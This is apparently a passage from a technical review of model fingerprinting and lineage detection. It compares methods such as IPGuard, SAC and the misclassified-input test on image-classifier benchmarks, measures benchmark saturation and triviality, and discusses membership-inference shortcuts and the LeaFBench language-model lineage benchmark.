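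Another rule is to clear the suspect as soon as it disagrees once. The figure of 0.001 for ten queries assumes this rule. The rule helps whenever δ_C is above zero, and with δ_C at 0.3, 11 queries cut the risk of a false match to 2%. But it suits only exact copies. If rounding the weights to 8 bits changes the answers to 5% of the queries the reference gets wrong, the rule clears the rounded copy 40% of the time after ten queries and 99% after 100, while a majority vote would almost certainly flag it.

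Lineage tests therefore need a cut-off that tolerates some disagreement but isn't fixed at one half. If modified copies repeat 90% of the reference model's mistakes and unrelated models repeat 60%, a majority vote would flag nearly all of both as copies, while a cut-off of 75 matches out of 100 would misclassify well under 1% of either. These two percentages can't be derived from theory, so the tester has to measure them on models known to be copies or unrelated.

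### Ordinary images against crafted ones

Most early methods relied on adversarial images. In 2022, Maho and colleagues showed that unaltered photographs could do better. They compared several ways of choosing photographs against their own implementation of IPGuard. Their collection of ImageNet classifiers gave 1,081 positive and 36,754 negative cases. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR.

| Inputs | 100 queries | 200 queries |
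|---|---|---|
| IPGuard's adversarial images | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Random photographs | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% classified correctly by the reference, 70% misclassified | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Photographs on which known models' answers vary most | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Comparing the 95.2% with IPGuard's 66.9% isn't quite fair, because finding the photographs on which answers vary most requires predictions from many other models. The 30/70 mixture needs only the reference model, and it still detected 91.1% of copies. Maho and colleagues also generated IPGuard's images with a faster attack than the one in the original paper, although they say the two attacks perform similarly. IPGuard did worse partly because of a disguise that earlier papers hadn't considered, in which the copier adds noise to each image several times and combines the answers. On pruned models and models with lower-precision weights, the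 two methods were about equal.

When a model returns one label per image, Maho and colleagues record only whether the label was right, then measure how strongly the two models' records depend on each other. They include some correctly classified images because if the reference were wrong on every query, its record would never vary and there would be no dependence to measure. The misclassified-input test doesn't need these images because it compares the wrong labels themselves. Maho and colleagues also argue that very hard images can be a poor choice, since a small modification may change the answer almost at random and hide the relationship between a copy and its original.

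More recently, crafted images have regained the lead in some comparisons. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pushes images towards the region where all the classes meet, groups them in fives, and keeps the 40 groups that best separate known copies from known unrelated models. Across 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, with 200 queries each, its AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.963. In all 11, it beat the Anna Karenina Heuristic, which in turn beat IPGuard. However, the paper describes the heuristic as adversarial examples made from misclassified images, so its baseline may not be the plain test that Godinot and colleagues defined.

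Much of IrisFP's advantage seems to come from the selection step. Geng and colleagues chose the groups using nine modified copies of the model and nine unrelated models. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, this gave an AUC of 0.916, against 0.785 for the heuristic. With only one model of each kind, the AUC was 0.792, according to the supplement to *IrisFP*. An owner with these 18 extra models could also use them to select misclassified images, but the comparison doesn't include that option. Preparing the queries for this reference model took about an hour with IrisFP and 11 seconds with the heuristic, so running the simple test first adds little time.

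## Which tasks are already solved, and why

Godinot and colleagues compared the misclassified-input test with four published methods: IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME. They reimplemented each method from its paper, reusing some of the original code, and also scored their roughly 100 recombinations. They used the model weights released with ModelReuse and SACBench, which gave them three sets of classifiers, for flowers, dogs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

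Their scores are true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Every run used the same models, so the variation between runs comes from the random choice of images. It doesn't show how a method would do on new models.

The misclassified-input test did about as well as the best of the four published methods on SACBench and the dog classifiers, and it beat all four on the flower classifiers.

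### Scores by task

Godinot and colleagues then grouped the positive pairs by how the copy was made and scored each group, with 100 queries per suspect. "Random images" in the table is a test that chooses its inputs at random.

| Kind of copy | Benchmark | Random images | IPGuard | ModelDiff | ZestOfLIME | SAC | Misclassified-input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
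| Fine-tuned | SACBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantized | ModelReuse | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transferred to a new task | SACBench | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | Both | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Extracted from probabilities | Both | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Extracted from labels | Both | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
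| Extracted from labels, then adversarially trained | SACBench | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Random images are enough to detect every identical or fine-tuned copy in these benchmarks, so neither task can show that one way of choosing inputs is better than another. Godinot and colleagues also consider the detection of quantized and transferred copies solved. This slightly overstates the results for transferred copies, since ZestOfLIME detected only 78% of them.

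IPGuard's perfect score of 1.00 on transferred copies is also odd, because IPGuard checks for particular labels, which a model with new classes no longer has. Guan and colleagues left its score blank for two of their three kinds of transfer. The 1.00 may come from the third, in which the copier adapts the model to distorted photographs of the same ten classes.

Detecting pruned copies is nearly solved. Some of the missed copies may be the MobileNet models in ModelReuse that lost 80% of their weights and hardly work any more.

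Extracted models are much harder to detect. On models extracted from labels, IPGuard and ModelDiff scored only slightly above 0.05, the score a test would get by flagging 5% of all suspects at random. SAC, the best method, still missed two in five. IPGuard scored only 0.02 on adversarially trained copies, which resist the kind of image it uses. Guan and colleagues point out that such a copy may misclassify fewer adversarial examples than an unrelated model does.

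SAC beat the simple test from Godinot and colleagues on all three kinds of extraction, by 3 to 13 percentage points, although they write that their test equals or surpasses all earlier methods. SAC had more information, because it uses the suspect model's probabilities and the simple test needs only labels.

In the last two rows, SAC and the misclassified-input test both did far better on copies disguised by adversarial training than on plain ones, even though the disguise should make copies harder to detect. This is probably because the disguised copies all come from SACBench, while the plain ones come from both benchmarks. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for SAC on models extracted from labels. If SAC did equally well on those models when Godinot and colleagues ran it, its score on the extracted models in ModelReuse must have been below 0.59.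 The scores in these rows therefore depend on the benchmark as well as the task. The same may be true of the perfect scores on fine-tuned copies, since those copies also come only from SACBench.

### What an average hides

The eight scores average 0.92 for SAC, 0.88 for the misclassified-input test, 0.76 for ZestOfLIME, 0.73 for ModelDiff and 0.72 for IPGuard. These averages don't show that IPGuard is worse than SAC only on the three kinds of extraction, where IPGuard averages 0.26 and SAC 0.80. On the other five tasks the two are equally good, with IPGuard averaging 0.99 and SAC 0.98.

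The average also depends on how many easy tasks the builder includes. If SACBench and ModelReuse had five more kinds of light modification, and both methods detected all of them, the gap between SAC's and IPGuard's averages would shrink from 0.20 to 0.12.

Li and colleagues reported that ModelDiff scored 91.7% on ModelReuse. It failed on every extracted model, but this lowered its score by only 8.3 percentage points because few of the pairs involved extraction.

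An owner worried about leaked weights could choose almost any of these methods, and might as well use the cheapest. If the owner's model is available only through a paid service, the extraction scores matter most, and the overall average predicts them poorly.

### Why SACBench looks easy

The two benchmarks contain slightly different modifications. ModelReuse has quantized copies, which are easy to detect, and SACBench has adversarially trained ones, which defeat methods based on adversarial examples. Godinot and colleagues say this difference explains why IPGuard and ModelDiff did worse on SACBench, but it doesn't explain why SAC and the misclassified-input test did so well there.

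They measured δ_C, the disagreement rate on the reference model's mistakes, for every pair in both benchmarks. In SACBench, the related pairs form one fairly tight cluster and the unrelated pairs form another at higher values. In ModelReuse, the values are much more spread out, and the two groups overlap heavily for both flowers and dogs.

Suppose, for example, that copies disagree with the reference on 10% to 30% of its mistakes and unrelated models disagree on 50% to 60%. A tester who sets the cut-off at 40% will make no errors. But if the ranges overlap, say 0% to 70% for copies and 40% to 90% for unrelated models, any cut-off will miss some copies, flag some unrelated models, or both, however accurately the tester measures the disagreement.

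The misclassified-input test estimates δ_C directly, so any gap between the two groups helps it. SAC also uses misclassified images, so the same gap probably helps it too. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the pairs in SACBench are "especially well suited" to SAC, the method that Guan and colleagues introduced with those pairs.

They also suspect that SACBench's models are too alike, which would make any method tested on them look better than it is. The way the models were made supports this. Guan and colleagues repeated each recipe five times per architecture, whereas Li and colleagues varied how many layers they retrained and how many weights they pruned.

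Results in the paper by Guan and colleagues already suggested that the benchmark was easy. When they gave SAC 100 ordinary images instead of specially chosen or altered ones, its average AUC on fine-tuning, pruning and extraction was still 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the version that pastes pieces of images together and flips the result. With ordinary images, SAC had a perfect AUC on fine-tuned copies, pruned copies and models extracted from probabilities. It scored lower only on models extracted from labels (0.88) and on adversarially trained ones (0.78).

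In the same experiment, using only images that the reference model got wrong was no better than using ordinary images. The average AUC was again 0.94. Guan and colleagues blame a shortage of images, since the model gets few wrong in a pool of 100.

### When a method's authors build the benchmark

A benchmark can favour its builders' method even when the builders are honest. Researchers usually design a new method to fix a weakness in older ones, so they include that weakness among the tasks. Guan and colleagues, who developed SAC, included adversarially trained copies, for example, because older methods performed poorly on them. On the CIFAR-10 copies, SAC had an AUC of 1.00 and IPGuard had 0.54, close to guessing. The task is realistic, but the researchers who developed IPGuard might not have included it in a benchmark of their own.

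The builders can also adjust their own method until it works on their models, but may run competing methods with standard settings. They choose the competing methods too. Li and colleagues, for example, compared ModelDiff with baselines they had put together themselves.

Comparing methods on someone else's models partly fixes this problem, and two later papers did so for the misclassified-input test. But each paper also introduced its own method, and the two aren't independent because they share most of their authors.

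The simple misclassified-input test did not match the best methods when Yang and colleagues tested seven methods on 120 modified copies and 120 independently trained models for each task. On CIFAR-10, it came fifth with an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.957 for their own method, AnaFP. It came fourth on CIFAR-100, sixth on MNIST (handwritten digits), and second on a set of protein structures, where only three of the methods could run. None of the methods that beat it on CIFAR-10 were among the four that Godinot and colleagues had reimplemented.

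Which tasks are solved also differs between benchmarks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, all seven methods had an AUC of at least 0.999 on pruned copies, but on fine-tuned copies they ranged from 0.658 to 0.979, with the misclassified-input test at 0.848. In the study by Godinot and colleagues, fine-tuning was solved and the failures were on pruning. The two studies used different metrics, but that can't explain the difference, because a test that catches every copy at a 5% false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.95. Fine-tuned copies evidently vary widely in how hard they are to identify.

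Distillation was hard for every method. AnaFP had the highest AUC, 0.756, and the misclassified-input test had 0.616. These results agree with the earlier ones on extraction, which trains a new model in much the same way.

AnaFP may have had an advantage because Yang and colleagues set it up using six copies made by fine-tuning and distillation, and the test set included other copies made in the same two ways. When they repeated the setup using only fine-tuned copies and unrelated models of a single architecture, the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.912, still above the best competitor's 0.878. The similarity between the setup and test models therefore explains only part of AnaFP's lead.

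Geng and colleagues found that the AUC of the misclassified-input test on adversarially trained copies ranged from 0.203 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, to 0.837 on MNIST. It was below 0.5 on three of the five datasets, which means the copies scored as less similar to the reference than unrelated models did. Geng and colleagues may have used altered versions of the misclassified images, which would make the test more vulnerable to adversarial training. But Yang and colleagues, who describe the queries simply as misclassified samples, also found a low AUC of 0.627 on adversarially trained copies. The score of 0.92 in SACBench therefore looks like a poor guide to how well the test works on such copies elsewhere.

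Geng and colleagues built the benchmark, but their method doesn't always score best on it. On adversarially trained MNIST models, it had an AUC of 0.704, lower than the misclassified-input test. UAP, an older method that applies one adversarial pattern to many images, beat both with an AUC of 0.946.

### Why more queries stop helping

Godinot and colleagues used 100 queries for every score in their breakdown, and more queries would have changed little for most methods. Scores levelled off at about 100 queries on SACBench and about 50 on ModelReuse. They infer that the useful number of queries depends on the benchmark, not the method. Guan and colleagues had likewise found that 50 misclassified images were enough for SAC to detect the various kinds of copy in their CIFAR-10 models.

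The overlap between related and unrelated pairs probably explains the plateau. Extra queries make the measured disagreement rate more precise. If a suspect disagrees with the reference on half of its mistakes, the typical error of the estimate is 7 percentage points with 50 queries, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400. Once this error is small compared with the differences between models, the remaining wrong verdicts come from copies that actually disagree with the reference more than some unrelated models do. More queries of the same kind cannot correct those verdicts.

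The overlap doesn't explain why ModelDiff and SAC got worse beyond 100 queries. Godinot and colleagues' explanation is that larger records look more alike for all models, but they didn't test it. Their plotted curves stop at 200 queries, too early to show the whole decline.

A small number of queries is also more practical, because a copier may notice and block thousands of unusual requests, and those requests could disrupt the service. But ZestOfLIME normally uses at least 1,000 queries, so its scores in the table, which were measured with a limit of 100, may understate how well it works for an owner who can send more.

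### Limits and later work

The study covers only image classifiers, and its three sets of models come from two benchmarks. Godinot and colleagues test four of the more than a dozen published methods they list, and they partly rewrote the code for these, so a low score could reflect a difference from the original code. They mention two open problems: copiers who know about the fingerprint and try to evade it, and models that handle something other than images.

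Neither Li's group nor Guan's appears to have published a reply. In December 2024, the same month Godinot and colleagues released their paper, Guan et al. extended SAC to face recognition and again compared it by AUC with IPGuard and two other methods from their 2022 experiments.

Godinot and colleagues published their code as a toolbox, QuRD, so that other researchers can run the same methods on new models. On their poster, they call the existing benchmarks "too simple" and show how to run the misclassified-input test on another set of models, TinyImageNetModels, in a few lines of code. Yang and colleagues used the test as a baseline, as did Geng and colleagues, but each team built its own collection of models for the main comparison.

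## Measuring whether a benchmark is saturated or trivial

Godinot and colleagues call the existing benchmarks too simple. They could mean either of two problems, which can occur separately. The best methods may all score about the same, so the benchmark can't rank them. Or a crude test may already succeed, so a high score is weak evidence for the more elaborate methods.

### Saturated, stagnated and trivially solvable

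*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores on it are statistically similar and close to the ceiling, and stagnated if those scores are similar but still some way below it.

MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is saturated. In the leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. But it isn't trivial, because a model has to write out each answer, and a program that always gave the same answer would get almost nothing right. GPT-2, the best model in the original 2021 paper, scored 6.9%.

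LiveBench had stagnated, with the top five models within 1.1 percentage points of one another at about 79%, even though its builders regularly update the questions so that models can't have memorised them.

WikiMIA is trivially solvable, although the published scores made it look hard. The task is to tell which Wikipedia passages were in a language model's training data. The best published method had a true positive rate of 43.2% at a 5% false positive rate. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached 94.7% with a classifier that used only the words in each passage and never queried the language model.

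A benchmark can also be both saturated and trivial. For example, in the tests by Godinot and colleagues, even random images were enough for a perfect score on identical and fine-tuned copies.

It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or stagnated, because nobody knows the highest achievable score. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which OpenAI found tests that reject correct solutions, so even a perfect programmer would score below 100%. Badly chosen model pairs can similarly lower the highest achievable score on a fingerprinting benchmark. If some pruned copies hardly work any more, the 94% that IPGuard and ModelDiff score on pruning may be close to the best possible result.

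### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the best scores cluster, in five steps:

1. Take the five highest scores, written as fractions. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with a smaller effective size, n^α. With the default α = 0.5, this is the square root of n.
3. Estimate the standard error of each score as √(s(1 − s) / n^α). This is roughly how much the score would vary if the builder drew new test items of the same kind.
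4. Divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of the gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α).
5. Compute the index, exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five scores are equal and falls quickly as they spread out. It is 0.37 when the gap equals its standard error and 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

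They use an effective size because some benchmarks have a few dozen items and others have hundreds of thousands. With the true sizes, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and almost always look unsaturated. As a result, the index no longer works as a significance test. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five models' scores in the data spanned 11.4 percentage points. This gives an R of 1.23, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With the true number of questions, R would be about 8.7.

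The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's 0.92, even though the best models get about a fifth of its questions wrong. The top score therefore has to appear next to the index, or a benchmark whose scores have only stagnated will look saturated.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 in the very high bin. These counts depend heavily on the settings. Only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin when Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, 23% when they changed it to 0, and 48% when they used the top three models instead of the top five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, and the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

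Benchmarks with more test items tended to have a lower index, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### The index applied to fingerprinting

The same calculation works for the scores Godinot and colleagues report for each kind of copy. The table assumes 100 pairs per task and α = 0.5, so the effective size is 10.

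| Kind of copy | Five best scores | Gap | Standard error of the gap | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pruned | 0.94, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.133 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Extracted from labels | 0.59, 0.46, 0.38, 0.14, 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.186 | 2.52 | 0.002 |

(For the fine-tuned copies, R would be zero divided by zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a tiny amount to the denominator in such cases, which makes R zero.)

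The index is consistent with the scores. Fine-tuning can't separate the methods, pruning separates them poorly, and extraction from labels separates them well. But the figures are only illustrative, because the number of pairs is an assumption and the standard error formula was designed for scores such as accuracy, which average over a fixed set of items. TPR at 5% FPR also depends on a threshold set from the unrelated pairs, and the formula doesn't include the uncertainty in that threshold. It also assumes the two scores are independent, although every method was tested on the same pairs.

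The settings matter as much here as they do for language models:

| Setting | Pruned | Extracted from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Five best methods, α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| Five best methods, α = 0 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Five best methods, α = 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Three best methods, α = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

Pruning can fall in any bin from low to very high, but its index is well above extraction's in every row.

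The index is also harder to use for fingerprinting because so few methods have scores on the same pairs. The top five models on a language-model leaderboard usually come from a long list, but Godinot and colleagues list only six tests for each task, including random images, so the fifth-best is the second-worst. On copies transferred to a new task, four tests have perfect scores and ZestOfLIME has 0.78. The index computed from the top five is 0.06, which is low even though the four best tests are tied. With the top four it would be 1. For a short list of methods, printing all the scores is more informative than relying on the index.

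### Checks for triviality

The index can't reveal that a benchmark is trivially solvable. For that, somebody has to run simple tests on it, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

1. **A constant answer.** Call every pair unrelated, or every pair related. This check exposes a bad choice of metric. ModelReuse has 71 negative pairs for each positive one, so if a researcher scored it by plain accuracy, a program that always answered "unrelated" would be right 98.6% of the time. With AUC, any constant answer gets 0.5, and its TPR at 5% FPR is zero.
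2. **Metadata only.** Compare the two models' architectures, sizes or release dates without running either model. If this works, the positive and negative pairs differ in something other than behaviour.
3. **One feature.** Run the models, but reduce each one to a single number, such as its accuracy, and call the pair related if the numbers are close.
4. **Random queries.** Send both models the same randomly chosen inputs and count the matching answers.

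SACBench shows why the metadata check is worth running. Its main reference model is a VGG network, and pruning or fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture. If its 20 unrelated models are evenly divided among four architectures, five of them are VGGs. A test that flags every VGG, without querying any model, would catch all the pruned and fine-tuned copies and clear 15 of the 20 unrelated models. Its AUC on those copies would be 0.875. But its false positive rate would be 25%, so it would catch none of the copies if that rate were capped at 5%. Whether the results reveal a shortcut can therefore depend on the metric.

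A test that uses only architecture and size doesn't work well on FingerBench, because it can't tell a copy from its mirror model. The 28 negatives that aren't mirror models could raise the test's AUC to at most 0.65. A one-feature test might do better by measuring whether the suspect is more accurate on one half of the training images than on the other, without using the reference model. On LeaFBench, which has seven foundation models, the obvious tests to run first are the constant answer and the metadata test.

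A success in the fourth check is a less serious problem than a success in the second, because comparing answers to random inputs is a real fingerprint, though a crude one. A benchmark that it solves may contain sound pairs but be too easy to show whether carefully chosen queries help. The random score also gives a baseline to subtract. On pruned copies, random images score 0.71 and the best methods 0.94, so choosing better queries and records accounts for at most 0.23 of that 0.94.

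If a check involves training a classifier, the tester should train and evaluate it on different reference models. Das and colleagues found a similar problem in BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts. Their word-based classifier had an AUC of 91.4%, but this fell to 80.3% when they put all of each author's books in either the training set or the test set, because some of the original score had come from recognising authors and characters.

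### The precedent in membership inference

Researchers learned the most from such checks in membership inference, the task of determining whether a given text was in a model's training data. A benchmark for this task needs texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members), just as a fingerprinting benchmark needs related and unrelated pairs. Researchers usually collected these texts after the model was released.

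Das and colleagues examined eight of these datasets and beat the best published result on every one without querying a model. In WikiMIA, the members came from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and the non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. They extracted the dates mentioned in each passage and called it a member if none was from 2023 or later. This rule had a true positive rate of 52.3% at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

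Other shortcuts were harder to foresee. In a collection of Project Gutenberg books, the builders had matched the publication years of members and non-members, but the site had changed the format of the notice at the top of each file, for example by linking to ".html" pages instead of ".htm" ones. A test that looked for such fragments had a TPR of 55.1% at 1% FPR, against 18.8% for the best attack. On three of the eight datasets, the test's margin over the best attack was tiny, such as 79.9% against 79.6%. Even there, the attack did no better than the test, despite having access to the model.

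Given these results, nobody can rule out from the scores that the published attacks relied on dates or file formats, though the results don't prove that they did. *Excess Separability* (2026) also argues that a high AUC isn't evidence of detecting memorised text if a test that ignores the model gets one too. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a study done at the same time, found strong differences in wording between members and non-members in six datasets used in more than ten papers.

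Later researchers built cleaner benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. It tested a saved copy, with texts already used in training as members and texts used only later as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance. Classifiers that never queried the model had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on The Pile, a large public text collection. Six published attacks did about the same, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

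*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) instead selected members that matched the non-members in quality, date and word frequencies as far as the data allowed. A classifier given only the words came within 0.02 of chance in every category. The best of 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples had an AUC of 0.68, and it was one of the oldest and simplest. The attacks found some real signal, mostly in purpose-built maths problems.

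Shi and colleagues then dropped the matching and chose members at random. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. Badly matched data can therefore change the ranking of methods as well as inflate their scores, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the results.

In fingerprinting, the counterpart of a shuffled split is an unrelated model that differs from the reference only in its random seed and has gone through the same modifications as the copies. If the builder makes enough of these models, a method can't use metadata or accuracy to tell them from the copies.

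### The effect of few pairs

Membership benchmarks can use thousands of texts, but every pair in a fingerprinting benchmark requires a trained model. With 20 negatives, one false alarm is a 5% false-alarm rate, and zero false alarms is only weak evidence of a low rate. A method whose true false-alarm rate is 14% will produce no false alarms on 20 unrelated models about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see no false alarms on 59 unrelated models, and to rule out a rate above 1%, the tester needs 299.

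AUC estimates are also noisy on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, which gave standard errors of about 0.013. For a test that guesses at random on 20 positives and 20 negatives, the standard error is 0.09. If a metadata test scores an AUC of 0.65 on a benchmark that small, the result could reflect a real shortcut or chance, so it is hard to show that a small benchmark is free of shortcuts.

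Counting pairs also overstates the evidence when many pairs share a parent, as in ModelReuse and FingerBench. A discount like the one Akhtar and colleagues used when they treated 100 items as 10 seems appropriate for such pairs, although their reason for it was different.

Few researchers report such uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

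### Saturated or solved?

Saturation may mean that the methods have become good enough. Akhtar and colleagues write that a task can count as solved if the benchmark is valid and the scores are near its ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied their index to different kinds of task and found that the saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. But on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks, the best models were tied well below a perfect score. Majumdar attributes this to questions that don't contain enough information to determine the answer, in which case a better model wouldn't help.

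Detecting an identical copy is the fingerprinting task that can most reasonably be called solved, but even there a perfect score depends on which unrelated models the benchmark includes. An unrelated model that disagrees with the reference model on only 1% of images has a 37% chance of matching it on all 100 images in a random sample. An identical copy also matches on all 100, so if more than 5% of the unrelated models do too, no threshold can catch the copies and keep the false positive rate at 5%.

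The claim is weaker for fine-tuned copies, since the perfect scores on SACBench didn't carry over to the models that Yang and colleagues built. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on pairs that somebody else built before calling a task solved. The unrelated models in those pairs should resemble the reference model in architecture, accuracy and training data. If the scores stay near the maximum, the task can still be a minimum requirement for new methods, but researchers should leave it out of the average they use to rank them.

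## Benchmarks for language-model lineage

Training a language model costs far more than training an image classifier, so the builders of language-model benchmarks rarely train their own pairs. They collect models that other people have uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing model weights. The copies are realistic because developers made them for their own purposes. But the builders can use only the unrelated models that companies have released, and their labels depend on what the uploaders disclose. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

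### How LeaFBench is built

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench from seven foundation models: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, Google's Gemma 2 and TinyLlama. A foundation model and everything derived from it form a lineage. The benchmark has 65 models with different weights, between 7 and 13 per lineage. Shao and colleagues also ran each lineage's instruction-tuned model (the version trained to follow requests) in 12 other ways without changing its weights, which added 84 instances for a total of 149.

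The instances cover 13 kinds of modification. Six change the weights: instruction tuning, full fine-tuning, parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA, quantization, merging and distillation. The other seven change only how the model runs. Shao and colleagues gave the model general, role-playing or step-by-step-reasoning prompts, varied how randomly it picks words, added retrieved documents, used a small model to reword the tester's questions, or added noise to the scores used to pick each word.

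The 13 reference models are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six foundation models, and the chat version of TinyLlama. Pairing each with all 149 instances, including itself, gives 1,937 pairs. A pair is positive if the suspect is a known derivative of the reference.

This total overstates how varied the pairs are. The 12 extra versions of an instruction-tuned model all have the same weights, so a method that reads only weights has 65 different suspects and 845 different pairs to test.

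### Results by access

Shao and colleagues ran eight methods. HuRef and PDF read the stored weights. HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together so that the product stays the same if a copier reorders the model's internal units. PDF, the parameter distribution fingerprint, measures the spread of the weights in each layer and compares how that spread varies across the layers of the two models. REEF runs both models on the same text and compares their internal activations, and Gradient compares statistics of the models' gradients.

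The other four methods, LLMmap, TRAP, MET and SEF, use only the suspect model's answers. MET is the change test of Gao and colleagues, used here for lineage. SEF is a simple baseline that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the lists.

| Method | What it reads | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
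| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% | 81.2% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | 89.2% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | 87.9% |

The answer-based methods perform close to chance on fine-tuned suspect models, with AUCs from 0.505 to 0.619. HuRef and PDF reach 0.98 on the same models.

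When each reference model is judged separately, HuRef and PDF both have an AUC of 1.000 for 12 of the 13 models, but only 0.937 and 0.877 for TinyLlama. Their partial AUCs for TinyLlama are identical, at 0.927, so they may be missing some of the same derivatives. One or two mislabeled models could cause this. HuRef does less well when a single threshold is used for all 13 reference models, missing 5.7% of derivatives at 1% FPR. TinyLlama alone can't account for that many misses, so HuRef's scores for different reference models aren't fully comparable.

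The answer-based methods generally do better when the reference model is instruction-tuned. TRAP's AUC averages 0.84 for the seven instruction-tuned references and 0.59 for the six pretrained ones. Shao and colleagues think this is because instruction-tuned models answer more predictably. The makeup of the benchmark may also contribute. An instruction-tuned reference has 19 to 25 positives, and 13 of them (the model itself and its 12 extra versions) run on exactly its weights, whereas a pretrained reference has only one such positive, the model itself.

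### A constant answer and a configuration file

Shao and colleagues don't report checking whether their benchmark is trivial to solve, but their model list makes two such checks possible. The figures in this part were calculated from that list and the models' published configuration files, and are not results from their paper.

The simplest check is to call every pair unrelated. Its accuracy depends on the labels, so assume that every pair within a lineage is positive. The seven lineages have 25, 20, 25, 20, 20, 19 and 20 instances. TinyLlama, with 19, has one reference model and the others have two, so the number of positive pairs is

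2 × (25 + 20 + 25 + 20 + 20 + 20) + 19 = 279.

The remaining 1,658 of the 1,937 pairs are negative, so always answering "unrelated" is right for 85.6% of pairs. A stricter definition of a derivative would not count some of the positive pairs, such as those where the reference is an instruction-tuned model and the suspect is its pretrained parent. Always answering "unrelated" would then be right more often.

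TRAP, Gradient and LLMmap are less accurate than flagging nothing, though LLMmap's shortfall is smaller than the variation between its runs. SEF and MET beat this constant answer by only 2.3 and 3.6 percentage points. The three weaker methods' scores do contain some information, since their AUCs are above 0.5, but their thresholds caused too many false alarms. As on ModelReuse, accuracy is misleading because negatives far outnumber positives.

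The other check compares models by their number of layers, layer width, and vocabulary size, all taken from the configuration files that accompany their weights.

| Lineage | Layers | Width | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 152,064 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5,120 | 152,064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 256,000 |
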